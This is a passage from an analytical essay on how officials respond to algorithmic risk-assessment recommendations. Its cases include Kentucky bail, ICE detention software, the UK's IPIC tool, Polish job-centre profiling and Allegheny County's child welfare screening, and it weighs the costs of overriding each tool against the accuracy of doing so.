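| Misdemeanours with a score of 0 | 66% | 14 to 15 | 22% |
| Cases near the cut-off, after removing the effect of labels | 16% | 4.6 to 6.2 | 30 to 40% |

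The recommendation clearly changed some decisions beyond the information it carried, but it was far from a directive. If the rate of lenient bail rose from 31% by 15 points or slightly more, the recommendation may have changed one decision in six or seven, and about half of the defendants with a lenient recommendation still had to post money or stay in jail.

### Why a judge might follow advice that tells her nothing new

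Albright's explanation is that the recommendation made mistakes cheaper for the judge. In her model, a judge who sets harsh bail faces some criticism if the defendant ends up in jail, since nobody can confirm that jail was necessary. A judge who sets lenient bail faces criticism if the defendant then misses court or is rearrested. If a defendant misbehaves after harsh bail, the judge pays nothing, because her strictness now looks wise. The expected costs are

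$$\text{harsh bail} = q \times D \qquad\qquad \text{lenient bail} = p \times B$$

where *q* is the chance that harsh bail leads to detention, *D* is the cost to the judge of detaining someone, *p* is the chance of misconduct after lenient bail, and *B* is the blame for it. The judge chooses whichever costs her less, so she is lenient when *p* is at most

$$\frac{q \times D}{B}$$

Suppose lenient bail carries a 0.2 chance of misconduct and harsh bail a 0.5 chance of detention. The judge counts detaining someone as a loss of 3 and being blamed for misconduct as a loss of 10. Her expected loss is 0.5 × 3 = 1.5 from harsh bail and 0.2 × 10 = 2 from lenient bail, so she sets harsh bail. Then the legislature recommends lenient bail. If something goes wrong, she can now point to the law, which cuts the loss from blame to 6. The chance of misconduct is still 0.2, so her expected loss from lenient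 bail falls to 0.2 × 6 = 1.2, and she switches to lenient bail.

She has learned nothing about the defendant, whose risk is still 20%, but the highest risk she will accept has risen from 15% (1.5 divided by 10) to 25% (1.5 divided by 6). She would have released someone with a 5% risk anyway, and she will still be harsh with someone at 40%.

Kentucky's results are hard to explain if recommendations only provide information, but they do not establish that blame is the reason. Judges may have thought that the legislature was entitled to set bail policy. They may also have taken the law as a reminder that jail does real harm. In the example, raising the cost of detention from 3 to 5 would raise the cost of harsh bail to 2.5, and the judge would become lenient without any change in blame. In a summary for the Minneapolis Fed, Albright writes that algorithms can work through "preferences as well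 as predictions", which fits all these explanations.

Her direct evidence about blame is anecdotal. Some New York City judges said in court that they were releasing people only because the law forced them to. In Milwaukee, after a man freed on low bail committed a lethal crime, the district attorney faced calls for his removal, partly because the bail was inconsistent with the man's risk assessment. A school therapist, asked about software that flags patients as high risk, wondered how anyone could "let them go" despite the flag.

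The therapist's question and the Milwaukee case both concern people who go against strict advice. Evidence from Kentucky can't address that situation because the state's law never recommended harsh bail. Judges there could gain protection by following the advice, but Rouvroy also argues that refusing advice exposes an official to more blame than having received none. Doctors and therapists would then be blamed more for the same missed diagnosis if software had flagged it. Testing this requires an experiment that keeps the mistake the same and varies only the advice, which anecdotes can't do.

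### More lenient bail, but few extra releases

The same law looks much less impressive in *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* (Stevenson, 2018), which draws on more than a million Kentucky criminal cases. Stevenson found a significant change in how judges set bail but only a small increase in the number of people released before trial. Failures to appear and pretrial crime also rose.

The two studies are compatible because they measure different things. Albright counts first decisions about money bail, and many defendants given money bail pay it and go home. If judges switch 15 of every 100 defendants to lenient bail, and ten of them would have paid money bail anyway, the lenient bail rate rises by 15 percentage points but only five more people leave jail. Kentucky judges can also reconsider when someone has not paid within 24 hours, so some of those five might have been released a day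 or two later even without the switch.

Stevenson found that the changes eroded over time as judges returned to their previous habits, while Albright's main figures are two-year averages. The erosion counts slightly against the theory that judges were seeking protection from blame, since the law still offered that protection. Perhaps judges learned that voters would not accept "the law recommended it" as an excuse, or perhaps they had complied at first because the law was new.

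Averages also hide differences among judges. The American Constitution Society (2018) reports that some judges usually follow release recommendations and others rarely do. A recommendation could therefore be nearly binding in one courtroom and irrelevant in another. Override data from Kentucky suggest that judges also gave recommendations different weight for Black and white defendants.

Kentucky has also tried taking the decision away from judges. In *No Money Bail, No Problems?* (2025), Albright studies a programme that automatically released people arrested for low-level offences. It cut their total hours in detention by 43%, while missed court dates rose by 3.3 percentage points and rearrests by a statistically insignificant 0.7 points. The programme and the recommendations applied to different defendants, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that a rule can have a much larger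 effect than advice.

### The recommendation as a costly default

McLaughlin and Spiess offer a more general theory, which they call recommendation-dependent preferences. In their model, the official cares about the same two mistakes as her employer, but she suffers an additional personal loss if she makes a mistake after going against the recommendation. That loss could come from audits or public backlash. It could also be psychological, because people tend to feel losses more strongly than gains of the same size, and the recommendation may set the point from which they measure a loss.

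In the welfare office, a needless delay costs 1 and a wrong payment costs 4, which gives the 20% threshold. Suppose an official who pays a wrong claim against advice to hold it suffers an extra loss of 5. Her personal threshold for paying falls to

$$\frac{1}{1 + 4 + 5} = 10\%$$

Suppose she also suffers an extra loss of 1 if she holds a rightful claim against advice to pay it. When the software recommends payment, her threshold rises to

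$$\frac{1 + 1}{1 + 4 + 1} \approx 33\%$$

If she thinks that the chance of a wrong claim is between 10% and 33%, she does whatever the software recommends.

This can lead her to act against her own sound estimates. The software recommends holding claim F, but a letter from the claimant's employer convinces her that the chance of a wrong claim is only 12%. The office would want her to pay, since 12% is below its threshold. For her, though, paying has an expected cost of 0.12 × 9 = 1.08 and holding has an expected cost of 0.88 × 1 = 0.88, so she holds the money. She can make the opposite mistake with claim D, which the software recommends paying. If an altered payslip raises her estimate to 30%, she ought to hold the claim, but she pays it because 30% is below her own threshold of 33%. She makes both mistakes because of the consequences she might face for disagreeing with the software, not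 because she trusts it too much.

The two penalties will not always be equally strong. A welfare office that checks a held claim will find out if it was valid, whereas a judge who jails someone against advice is unlikely to be seen to have made a mistake. This may be why Albright's model, in which following lenient advice reduces blame, fits Kentucky better than one in which judges are penalized for ignoring that advice.

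McLaughlin and Spiess conclude that a designer should allow for the official's reluctance. If staff are afraid to refuse advice to hold a claim, the software should give that advice less often, even in some cases where an ordinary algorithm would recommend holding. It could also give no recommendation when the risk is unclear. The official could then infer that the risk is somewhere in the middle, and she would be free to apply the office's 20% threshold to everything she knows. Where officials read a high score as advice, the designer might have to withhold the score too, losing some useful information. The argument for this rests on a mathematical model, not observed behaviour, although Douglas County's caseworkers did fall back on their own judgment when a score was in the middle of the range.

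Whether pressure to follow a recommendation does harm depends on how well the official's incentives already match the public interest. In McLaughlin and Spiess's basic model they match, so any extra pressure makes decisions worse. Albright points out that they may not. If a defendant's misconduct would harm society by 6 units but harm the judge by 10 through blame, she will jail too many people, and a recommendation that reduces the harm from blame to 6 corrects this.

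### Wrong sums and close elections

Kentucky's recommendation came from the legislature, so judges may have been responding to the authority of a new law. Bushway, Owens and Piehl (2012), in *Sentencing Guidelines and Judicial Discretion*, avoid this problem by studying arithmetic mistakes. Sentencing guidelines turn facts about a crime and a criminal record into a recommended sentence, and people sometimes get the calculation wrong. According to Albright's summary, recommendations that were mistakenly too high or too low changed the sentences judges gave, holding other features of the case constant.

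If two burglars have the same record and committed the same crime, but someone adds up one man's points incorrectly, his recommended sentence can come out longer even though the judge has the same facts about both men. If he then gets a longer sentence, the recommendation is the likely reason. A judge who didn't notice the mistake might still have treated the figure as information about how serious the crime was, so the study is better evidence that recommendations matter than that judges fear blame. It also shows that a recommendation can have this effect without machine learning.

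Elections provide evidence on the role of blame because they change how closely the public watches a judge but not her legal powers. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2024) examines bail judges who faced competitive partisan elections. Just before an election, these judges were much more likely to follow an algorithm's recommendation to detain high-risk defendants, and their decisions returned to normal shortly afterwards. Pretrial misconduct changed little, so the additional detentions seem to have done little for public safety.

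This fits Porter's history of the Corps of Engineers, since the judges relied on the algorithm when they were most exposed to hostile outsiders. But a judge who wants to look tough before an election might detain more high-risk defendants even without an algorithm's recommendation. In earlier work that Albright cites, Angelova and colleagues found that judges became harsher after an unrelated local defendant was arrested for a violent crime. The finding about elections shows that scrutiny affects whether decisions match the advice, but some of the additional matches may have been coincidental.

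### Immigration officers lose the option to release

United States Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) uses software to help decide whether to detain people who face deportation. The software rates each person's risk of fleeing and risk to public safety, then recommends what to do. According to *Injustice and the Disappearance of Discretionary Detention under Trump* (Koulish and Evans, 2020), an officer either agrees or gives reasons for disagreeing, and a supervisor makes the final decision.

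On 5 June 2017, ICE changed its risk assessment software so that it could recommend only detention or referral to a supervisor, and no longer release. Hausman (2025), in *Risk Assessment as Policy in Immigration Detention Decisions*, compared decisions shortly before and after that date. Releases, including releases on bond, fell from around 10% of decisions to around 5%. Officers followed recommendations to detain at only a slightly lower rate than before. Supervisors became more likely to overrule officers who ordered a release against the recommendation.

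After the change, the software recommended detention in more than nine out of ten cases. An officer can learn very little about any one person from advice that is nearly always the same. If officers had been using the tool for information, they should have started to discount it, but Hausman finds that they barely did.

The study can't show how much of the fall was due to the missing recommendation. ICE changed the flight-risk scores at the same time, so the predictions changed along with the advice. Albright considers her own setting a cleaner test for this reason. ICE also cut referrals to supervisors by two-thirds, and some of the people no longer referred might otherwise have been released.

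The political climate had changed as well. Koulish and Evans examined about 33,000 cases from ICE's New York City office and found that officers began to disagree with the software's recommendations in February 2017, shortly after Donald Trump became president and four months before the software changed. A gradual hardening of attitudes would not easily explain a sudden drop in June, but it may have made officers more willing to accept the new advice.

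Before the change, ICE officers overrode well over half of the recommendations to release someone and almost none of the recommendations to detain. Fear of a visible mistake does not seem to explain this, because judges have the same reason for fear, yet in one criminal court setting that Hausman cites, they overrode only 12% of release recommendations and more than half of detention recommendations. Hausman suggests that ICE officers' lack of independence may explain the difference. Their supervisors can reverse them, so they may follow recommendations only when these match what their supervisors want.

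An ICE spokesperson described the change more mildly in Vice's *ICE Modified Its Risk Assessment Software So It Automatically Recommends Detention*, saying that the tool could still make recommendations about who was eligible for bond. But Koulish and Evans report that it had stopped recommending bond in February 2015. Hausman thinks ICE made a policy decision to detain more people and carried it out through software, and he argues that an agency should make such changes as openly as any other policy change.

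Officials also influenced the software. Koulish and Evans report that ICE revised the scoring in December 2013 to accommodate disagreements between the software's recommendations and supervisors' final decisions. They also believe that officers' dissent in early 2017 led ICE to remove the release option that June. When an agency changes the software's recommendations to match what its staff already do, a high acceptance rate afterwards is poor evidence that the staff are obeying the software.

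## What it costs an official to refuse

ICE officers and Kentucky's judges had to give a reason for refusing a recommendation, though in Kentucky a few words were enough. Rouvroy's argument depends on a heavier duty to justify refusal, one that turns advice into an order and that only quantifiable reasons can meet. Both claims concern what happens when an official tries to refuse, which differs a good deal between a British immigration office, a Polish job centre and an American clinic.

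### One button to accept

The Home Office, which runs Britain's immigration system, has a tool called Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases (IPIC) that suggests which case enforcement staff should work on next. Each of its "business rules" sets which records to include and exclude, and produces a ranked list with a suggested action. A rule might pick out people whose appeals have failed and suggest starting a "return", the Home Office's word for sending someone out of the country. Managers can narrow the list to suit their priorities.

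For the caseworker, the process runs roughly as follows:

1. She opens the list and reads the recommendation at the top.
2. If she agrees, she accepts it. The Guardian, which reported on the training manuals in 2024, described this as a click on one button, with no explanation required.
3. If she disagrees, she has to explain why. EIN, a British website on immigration law, repeats the Guardian's account that she must write an explanation and tick boxes about her reasons.
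4. If she has accepted, she still has to enter the action in the Home Office's main casework system before anything happens to the migrant.
5. She can change her mind, but she has longer to reverse a rejection than an acceptance.

Rejecting a recommendation clearly requires more justification than accepting one, but it is uncertain how much of a burden this is. Privacy International's *Automating the hostile environment*, an analysis by the campaign group that obtained the manuals, mentions only "an explanation" for rejecting. The burden is hardly heavier than Kentucky's if a caseworker can tick a ready-made reason and type two words beside it, but much heavier if she has to write a paragraph that her manager reads.

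Because of the fourth step, accepting a recommendation may also take more work overall than rejecting it. Accepting takes less work on that screen, but it leads to an entry in another system and then to the action itself, while a rejection may end the matter. The lower effort on the screen therefore pushes people towards accepting mainly if managers count completed actions, or if a rejected case comes back to the same person.

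Privacy International treats the longer period for reversing a rejection as another push towards acceptance. The longer period could also encourage rejection, since a cautious caseworker could prefer the choice she can undo for longer. But it also gives a manager more time to talk her out of a rejection. She has less time to undo an acceptance she made too quickly, which is probably the more serious problem because the migrant bears the consequences.

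Suppose a caseworker has to explain her decision only when she rejects a recommendation, and she accepts 95 and rejects five. Someone who checks her work later will find five explanations to criticise and none for the 95 acceptances. Even a fair reviewer will find it easier to fault the refusals, so the paperwork rule can produce some of the uneven blame that Rouvroy describes.

### What the Home Office says

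The Home Office disputes most of this. The ICO's *Freedom of Information Act 2000 (FOIA) Decision notice* (2024), which decided how much of the tool's documentation the public could see, records its account. The Home Office says IPIC is not an automated decision-making tool, was not trained on data, and does no profiling. It says staff "are encouraged to reject" recommendations they think are inappropriate and have no targets for how many to accept or reject. It also says it tests a random sample of data from its rules every year.

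On this account, IPIC only puts cases in order and does not recommend whether to grant an application or release someone on bail. Refusing a recommendation would then be a fairly small matter, since the caseworker would be declining to work on a file that day, not deciding what should happen to the person in it.

The Home Office's definitions don't fully fit this account. It told the regulator that accepting a recommendation means that "the immigration action is appropriate", so a caseworker who clicks the button has judged the action and not just the order of her work. Privacy International adds that the training materials refer to recommendations about returns, bail conditions and the scheme under which EU citizens kept their right to live in Britain after Brexit. The regulator disagreed with an argument that the training guide indicated a broader use.

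The regulator accepted the Home Office's description and let it keep the remaining redactions, because migrants could use the redacted details to avoid enforcement. But the regulator was deciding what the Home Office had to publish. It did not observe caseworkers, and its finding that staff can reject recommendations is little evidence of how often they do.

The lack of targets for accepting recommendations helps the Home Office's case less than it might seem. Privacy International points to general casework targets and backlogs, which can discourage officials from refusing a recommendation when refusing takes longer, even if no manager mentions IPIC.

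### The complaint of August 2025

On 18 August 2025, Privacy International asked the regulator to stop the Home Office from processing data through IPIC and a second tool, the Electronic Monitoring Review Tool (EMRT). The legal submission, which Computer Weekly described as 94 pages long, covers much more than refusals, including secrecy, the reuse of data the Home Office had collected for other purposes, and the possibility of filtering cases by nationality.

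In *PI alerts regulator about the use of algorithms by the UK Government*, Privacy International argues that "design nudges", such as requiring an explanation for a rejection and setting unequal time limits, discourage fair scrutiny. It thinks that in some cases the tools may in effect be making the decision alone, which raises a legal question about how much human involvement is enough.

The EMRT supports quarterly reviews of migrants whom the Home Office tracks by GPS. According to Privacy International, reviewers can accept or reject a recommendation, typically to keep the person on an ankle tag or to move them to a device that they carry. A reviewer who thinks that tracking should end altogether has no obvious way to record that view in the tool. The software also calculates a "harm score" that sets how long someone must wear the tag. Apparently no one reviews this score, so an official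 who disagrees with it could not change it even if she were willing to write an explanation.

The complaint documents how the software works and the instructions in the staff manuals, but it does not establish how caseworkers use the software. They might reject recommendations freely, as Pennsylvania's judges ignored theirs, or they might accept hundreds a day with little scrutiny. Privacy International's *Complaint against the UK’s automated recommendation tools in immigration operations* reported no outcome from the regulator as of the end of May 2026.

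Privacy International mentions one kind of refusal that should be easy. The Home Office's records have listed thousands of people with the wrong name, photograph or immigration status. A caseworker who notices that a recommendation concerns the wrong person can explain her refusal in a sentence, and few managers would object. But to notice the error she has to spend time opening the file and checking it, and no rule about explanations requires that of someone who is going to accept the recommendation.

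### Polish clerks who did not say no

From 2014 to 2019, Poland's job centres sorted unemployed people into three profiles that determined what help each person could get, and they did this for long enough to leave a record of overrides. A clerk interviewed the person and entered the answers in a computer questionnaire. The software scored how far the person was from the labour market and how ready they were to work, then combined the scores into a profile. People in the first profile were supposed to need little more than job offers. People in the second could get most kinds of training and support. Those in the third, whom the software rated furthest from work, could get very little.

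Clerks could change the algorithm's decisions, but they had questioned fewer than one in a hundred, Jędrzej Niklas reported for the research organisation AlgorithmWatch in 2019. Niklas, who had studied the system for the Polish campaign group Panoptykon, said the likely reasons included lack of time and fear of repercussions from supervisors. These are close to Rouvroy's first two premises.

A clerk who changed a profile also attracted attention that colleagues who left profiles alone did not. *When a Human Says “No” to a Computer* (Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska, 2022) cites a 2014 labour ministry report that used qualitative data from the system to analyse the reasons for profile changes. Clerks therefore seem to have left written reasons that officials in Warsaw could read. The ministry had no comparable reasons from clerks who left the profile alone.

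Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska used interviews, documents and statistics, and found that clerks were critical of the algorithm but reluctant to override it. This supports Rouvroy against the view that automation bias is the whole problem, since the clerks mostly let the advice stand even though they distrusted it.

However, the same study found that clerks also worked around the algorithm without openly correcting it. These workarounds can look like acceptance in the statistics, as with the Virginia officers who adjusted their entries. The true share of Polish cases in which a clerk's judgment prevailed was therefore probably above 1%, though nobody can say by how much.

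In *How Context Matters*, Sztandar-Sztanderska (2025) grouped the influences on such clerks into policy, organisation, professionalism and technology. She objects that earlier research concentrated on people's cognitive tendency to rely too much on machines and neglected the setting in which people work.

A clerk who thinks a man belongs in the second profile, not the third, could face an obstacle under each heading. The policy might not make clear whether she may change profiles in cases like his. Her office might give her only ten minutes per interview. She might lack the professional training or standing to insist on her own judgment. The software might require her to type a reason before the next screen opens. Removing that requirement would be easy, but she would still have only ten minutes and an unclear policy.

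Rouvroy's list of what gives advice its force overlaps with Sztandar-Sztanderska's, but Rouvroy puts more weight on the individual's psychology, while Sztandar-Sztanderska lists professionalism separately. The difference matters for reform because an agency can't do much about how brave its clerks are, but it can train them and tell them plainly when they may disagree.

### An alleged target of 1%

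A lawsuit against the American health insurer UnitedHealth alleges far harsher pressure than anything in the British or Polish cases, which UnitedHealth denies. The case concerns nH Predict, software from UnitedHealth's subsidiary naviHealth that estimates how long an older patient will need care in a nursing home or rehabilitation centre after leaving hospital. Patients' families sued in a federal court in Minnesota in November 2023. They say the insurer stopped paying when the predicted time ran out, even when doctors thought the patient needed longer.

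The plaintiffs allege that naviHealth told its employees to keep stays within 1% of the prediction, and that it disciplined or dismissed those who deviated, regardless of what the patient needed. For a predicted stay of 20 days, 1% is about five hours. If the allegation is true, employees could hardly treat the prediction as advice.

If managers applied such a target to each patient, an employee could almost never grant an extra day. She would have a little more room if they applied it to her average. For 50 patients predicted to stay 20 days each, or 1,000 days in total, the margin would be ten days. She could give all ten to one frail patient, but to give a second patient more time, she would have to send someone else home early.

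UnitedHealth says that nH Predict does not make coverage decisions. The company describes it as a guide that helps staff tell families and care providers what assistance a patient may need, and says that coverage depends on the insurance plan and the criteria of Medicare, the federal programme for older people. Both sides could be partly right, because a company can have a written policy that predictions are only a guide while a manager in one office judges employees by how closely they match the predictions.

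In February 2025 the judge dismissed several claims because federal Medicare law overrides them, but he let the case continue on the claims that UnitedHealth had broken its agreements with patients. An order in March 2026 concerned discovery, the stage at which each side has to hand over evidence, and left the allegations unproven. Internal messages about targets and firings would be much better evidence than either side's description. Until a court weighs them, the case mainly illustrates what a binding recommendation would look like and does not confirm that one existed here.

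### When doctors had to write a justification

None of these cases isolates the effect of having to give reasons. The Polish clerks also had short interviews and nervous managers, and the naviHealth employees allegedly faced dismissal. The best causal evidence comes from a randomised trial in medicine that did not involve machine learning.

In *Effect of Behavioral Interventions on Inappropriate Antibiotic Prescribing Among Primary Care Practices*, Meeker, Linder and colleagues (2016) studied 248 clinicians in 47 practices in Boston and Los Angeles. They looked at infections such as acute bronchitis and influenza, for which guidelines advise against antibiotics because the drugs do not help. In some randomly chosen practices, a clinician who ordered an antibiotic anyway saw a prompt asking her to justify it in her own words. Her answer would appear in the patient's record as an "antibiotic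 justification note". If she left it blank, the record would show that she had given no justification. She could avoid the note by cancelling the order.

Over 18 months, inappropriate prescribing fell from 23.2% of visits to 5.2% in practices with the prompt. It also fell in practices without any of the trial's interventions, from 24.1% to 13.1%, perhaps partly because clinicians there had received some education about the guidelines and knew researchers were watching. The estimated effect of the duty to justify is the difference between the two declines, about 7 percentage points.

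Two other interventions help interpret the result, because extra information on the screen affected clinicians less than knowing that somebody might judge them. Showing clinicians a list of alternative treatments when they ordered an antibiotic had no statistically clear effect compared with the control practices. Sending them regular emails saying whether they were among the best performers reduced prescribing by about 5 points.

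Linder, Meeker and colleagues followed the practices for a year after switching the prompts off. Inappropriate prescribing rose from 6.1% to 10.2% where clinicians had previously had to justify it, while it continued to fall slightly in the control practices. If the prompts had taught clinicians something about bronchitis, the improvement should have lasted. Many of them seem to have known the guideline all along and followed it more closely when they had to justify departing from it.

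The trial is good evidence for Rouvroy's claim that a duty to justify refusals can change what professionals do, even when nobody limits how often they refuse or asks for figures. It is also evidence against her assumption that such a change is a loss. Antibiotics can cause side effects and encourage resistant bacteria, so most patients in the trial were probably better off when embarrassment about writing a justification kept their doctor from prescribing them.

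But the duty did not turn the guideline into an order. Clinicians still prescribed against it in about one visit in twenty, and they could do so by typing a sentence. Some may also have withheld a prescription that an unusual patient needed, which a prescribing rate would not show. The benefit depended on the strong evidence behind the guideline. Requiring the same note from an immigration caseworker would presumably make her refuse less often too, but nobody has shown that IPIC's recommendations are good enough to justify the requirement.

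### Five ways to make refusal expensive

In McLaughlin and Spiess's model, an official is penalized only for refusals that turn out to be wrong, so the threat of blame does not deter one who is certain she is right. Paperwork can still deter her, because she has to do the same amount whether she is right or wrong.

The welfare office makes the difference easy to calculate. Keep its costs of 1 for a needless delay and 4 for a wrong payment, and suppose that refusing advice to hold a claim costs the official *c* in time and trouble. If *p* is the chance that the claim is wrong, paying costs her 4*p* + *c* and holding costs her 1 − *p*. She pays only when

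$$p < \frac{1 - c}{5}$$

| Cost of refusing, where a needless delay costs 1 | Highest risk at which she would still pay |
|---|---|
| 0 | 20% |
| 0.25 | 15% |
| 0.5 | 10% |
| 1 | She never pays |

If the cost of refusing were 1, the official would hold a claim she knew was valid. Although only the paperwork would have changed, the advice would then be an order in Rouvroy's full sense.

The table assumes that the official gives the claimant's delay as much weight as the office does. If she gives every harm to the office and its claimants only a tenth of that weight, a form with a burden of 0.1 will have the same effect on her as a form with a burden of 1 in the table. A very small burden can therefore stop an indifferent official from ever refusing a recommendation while barely affecting a conscientious one. This may partly explain why a single explanation box seems trivial to the managers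 who designed it and decisive to the people who complain about it.

Needing a supervisor's approval adds another difficulty, because the official does the paperwork without knowing whether the refusal will be approved. Suppose refusing costs 0.25 and the supervisor approves half of all refusals. This halves the expected benefit of trying to refuse without reducing the paperwork, so the highest risk at which the official would try to refuse falls from 15% to 10%. If the supervisor approves a quarter of refusals or fewer, the official will not ask. The supervisor would then see hardly any refusals and might conclude that the staff agreed with the software.

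The forms of cost also differ in whether a good reason gets rid of them.

| Form of cost | Where it appears | Does a good reason help? |
|---|---|---|
| Tick boxes | IPIC, according to press accounts | Yes, if one of the boxes fits |
| Free text | The antibiotic trial; Virginia's pretrial officers | Usually, although a later reader may disagree |
| Supervisor's approval | ICE | Only if it persuades the supervisor |
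| Numerical limit | Virginia's 15% guideline; the alleged 1% target at naviHealth | Not once the official has reached the limit |
| Discipline | Alleged at naviHealth | Only if managers take reasons into account |

Of these, tick boxes probably take the least time, but whoever writes the list decides which reasons an official can give. If the welfare office's options are "data error", "new evidence" and "duplicate claim", an official who wants to pay because of an eviction has to misdescribe her reason or give none. Free text takes longer but lets her state her actual reason.

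A numerical limit works differently because each refusal leaves fewer for other cases. A Virginia officer near the 15% guideline has to consider whether to save his remaining overrides for other defendants, so he may follow the recommendation even when this defendant's circumstances strongly justify an override. Virginia's limit was less strict in practice because officers found ways around it. The alleged naviHealth target would have been much stricter, since it came with the threat of dismissal.

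Disciplining one employee also affects the others. If an office dismisses someone for refusing too often, the rest learn that refusing is risky, even without a written policy. They may not know how many refusals were too many, in which case it is safest never to refuse.

### Where the numbers come in

None of these systems is known to require officials to support a refusal with figures, so they offer no support for the most literal version of Rouvroy's claim. Kentucky's judges could say "flight risk", New York's parole rule calls for an individualized reason, and American clinicians could type any reason they liked. The Polish ministry analysed clerks' reasons as qualitative data. Accounts of IPIC mention explanations and boxes but no calculations. A bank or an insurer may well demand statistics from employees who reject a model's recommendation, but researchers know only about systems that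 someone has studied, sued over or got a government to disclose through repeated requests.

Several of these offices measure refusals but not the reasons for them. Virginia counts overrides as a share of recommendations. The alleged naviHealth target was based on the difference between a patient's actual and predicted stay. Tick boxes record some information about reasons, but a manager can still count how often each official chose "other" without reading the explanations.

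A limit on the number of refusals is in some ways worse for the official than the rule Rouvroy had in mind. If her managers demanded quantifiable arguments, she could at least look for some, as the railways did when they attacked the Corps of Engineers' forecasts. A limit applies however good her arguments are. A Virginia officer who has used up his overrides gains nothing under the guideline by producing an excellent statistical analysis to support another.

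Rouvroy's fifth step could be revised to fit this evidence by saying that officials can refuse a recommendation by explaining why in writing, as long as they don't refuse too often or depart too far from it. The revised claim covers fewer offices than Rouvroy's, because many have no such limits. It also leaves more room for mercy than she expected. Where a written explanation is enough and nobody counts refusals, an official can pay a claim because the tenant faces eviction next week, and give that as the reason.

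## Whether departures make decisions more accurate and fairer

The duty to justify refusals could help patients in the antibiotic trial because the guideline was sound. Likewise, with other recommendations, pressure to comply does little harm if officials who override the tool mostly add errors of their own, but a lot of harm if they mostly correct the tool's errors.

Whether departures make decisions more accurate and fairer depends on how well people decide after they have seen a recommendation and refused it, which Meehl's contests and the New York bail simulation did not measure. The two best-studied groups are bail judges and the staff of a child abuse hotline, and the results seem to conflict.

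### Bail judges who overrode the algorithm

In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) studied bail judges in a large mid-Atlantic city that was among the first in the United States to adopt a pretrial risk assessment. The judges see a risk score and a recommendation to release or detain, and they often override the recommendation for both low-risk and high-risk defendants. By law, they may consider only information that bears on whether the defendant will miss court or be arrested again, which makes it unusually clear what counts as a good decision.

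Counting how many released defendants misbehave would be unfair to lenient judges, who will see more misconduct because they release more people, even if they are excellent at spotting risk. Angelova and colleagues instead compare each judge to the algorithm at her own release rate. If she releases 80 of every 100 defendants, they compare misconduct among her 80 with misconduct among the 80 with the lowest risk scores. A judge who overrides the algorithm only because she wants to release more people would choose the same 80 and get the same result. To do better than the algorithm, she must be better at predicting who will misbehave.

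As in the New York simulation, nobody knows how the detained defendants among the algorithm's 80 would have behaved. Angelova and colleagues also make use of the near-random assignment of cases to judges, but they use it to project a trend. Take all the defendants whose scores fall below some cut-off, and suppose that three judges treat them as follows:

| Judge | Share of these defendants released | Misconduct among those released |
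|---|---|---|
| Strict | 70% | 10% |
| Middling | 80% | 11% |
| Lenient | 90% | 12% |
| Projection | 100% | 13% |

Misconduct rises by one percentage point for every ten points of leniency, so a judge who released all of these defendants would probably have a misconduct rate of about 13%. The algorithm would release all of them, so its estimated misconduct rate is 13%. If a judge with the same overall release rate as the algorithm has a misconduct rate of 16%, she has done three points worse. Angelova and colleagues repeat this calculation at many cut-offs so that they can match every judge's release rate.

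The last row is a projection, and it would be too low if the defendants whom even lenient judges detain are far more dangerous than the trend suggests. Angelova and colleagues got similar results when they fitted the trend in other ways, and when they stopped the trend at the most lenient judge and calculated limits for everyone else.

In a working paper about one city, 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm and the other 10% did better. On average, the judges' discretion increased misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, or about 15%. Nearly 70% of the judges could have had less misconduct by flipping a coin to decide whom to override. The exact shares may not hold elsewhere, but the results are strong evidence that a typical judge's override can be worse than no override.

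### What the better judges did differently

The better judges were similar to the weaker ones in demographics, politics and years of experience, although far fewer of them had worked in law enforcement. They also overrode the algorithm about as often, at similar risk scores and for defendants who looked similar in the data.

The better and weaker judges seem to differ in how they used information that the algorithm lacked. Angelova and colleagues built a second algorithm to imitate the judges' release decisions using only the facts in the data. The better judges outperformed this imitation, so they probably learned something useful from what they saw or heard in court. The weaker judges did worse than their imitation, which suggests that whatever they added was mostly noise. Dawes and colleagues had found that experts' intuition adds little to a weighted sum of the facts, and most of these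 judges fit that pattern.

The weaker judges gave too much weight to facts such as an out-of-state address, which is a poor predictor of risk. It was also mainly these judges who became harsher after an unrelated defendant was arrested for a violent crime, with no detectable benefit. In a survey, they gave more importance to demographic factors such as race, while the better judges put more emphasis on mental health, drug use and financial resources.

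The weaker judges also set money bail more often, while the better judges were more likely to order counselling or treatment for addiction. If treatment helps a defendant stay out of trouble, a judge who orders it may have a low misconduct rate because she changed what the defendant did, not because she predicted it. An algorithm that only ranks people by risk can't change behaviour in this way. Some of the better judges' apparent skill at prediction may therefore be skill at choosing conditions of release.

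A limit on overrides would separate the two groups poorly, since they override at similar rates. Virginia's 15% guideline, for example, would restrain a judge with good reasons for overriding as much as one who reacts to recent news.

Hiring may be different. According to Angelova and colleagues, Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2018) found that managers who frequently overrode hiring tests ended up with worse hires overall. This finding provides little evidence about managers who rarely override the tests.

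Results from medicine are mixed. Angelova and colleagues cite research by Abaluck and co-authors on patients with atrial fibrillation, a heart rhythm disorder, in which most departures from the guidelines had no measurable justification. But Finkelstein and co-authors found that doctors and their close relatives follow medication guidelines less often than other patients do. People with medical knowledge and a strong reason to choose well sometimes think, perhaps correctly, that a guideline is wrong for them.

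### Allegheny County's default to investigate

Staff at the child welfare hotline in Allegheny County, which includes Pittsburgh, decide whether to investigate reports of suspected neglect. State law requires an investigation when a report alleges abuse. Since August 2016, the Allegheny Family Screening Tool has given staff a score from 1 to 20, based on records from child welfare, courts, jails and other public services. The score mainly reflects the chance that a court will remove a child from the home within two years.

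The tool began as a prediction with a recommendation at the top of the scale. If a child's predicted risk of removal scored 18 or more, the screen labelled the case a "mandatory" investigation, and a worker who wanted to close it needed a supervisor's approval. The county has since added a recommendation at the bottom. In a 2024 review of research on such tools, the Allegheny County Department of Human Services describes the current rules:

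- If the score is 18 to 20 and a child under 16 lives in the household, the screen shows "high-risk protocol" instead of a number, and the default is to investigate.
- If the score is 12 or lower and every child is at least seven, the screen shows "low-risk protocol", and the default is to close the case.
- Otherwise the worker sees the score and no recommendation.

The county's default of investigating high-risk cases is harder to refuse than its default of closing low-risk ones. Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan (2026) explain in *Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems* that closing a high-risk case requires a supervisor's explicit approval, whereas investigating a low-risk case does not. New York's parole rule instead makes detention harder, by requiring extra reasons from officials who want to detain someone with low scores.

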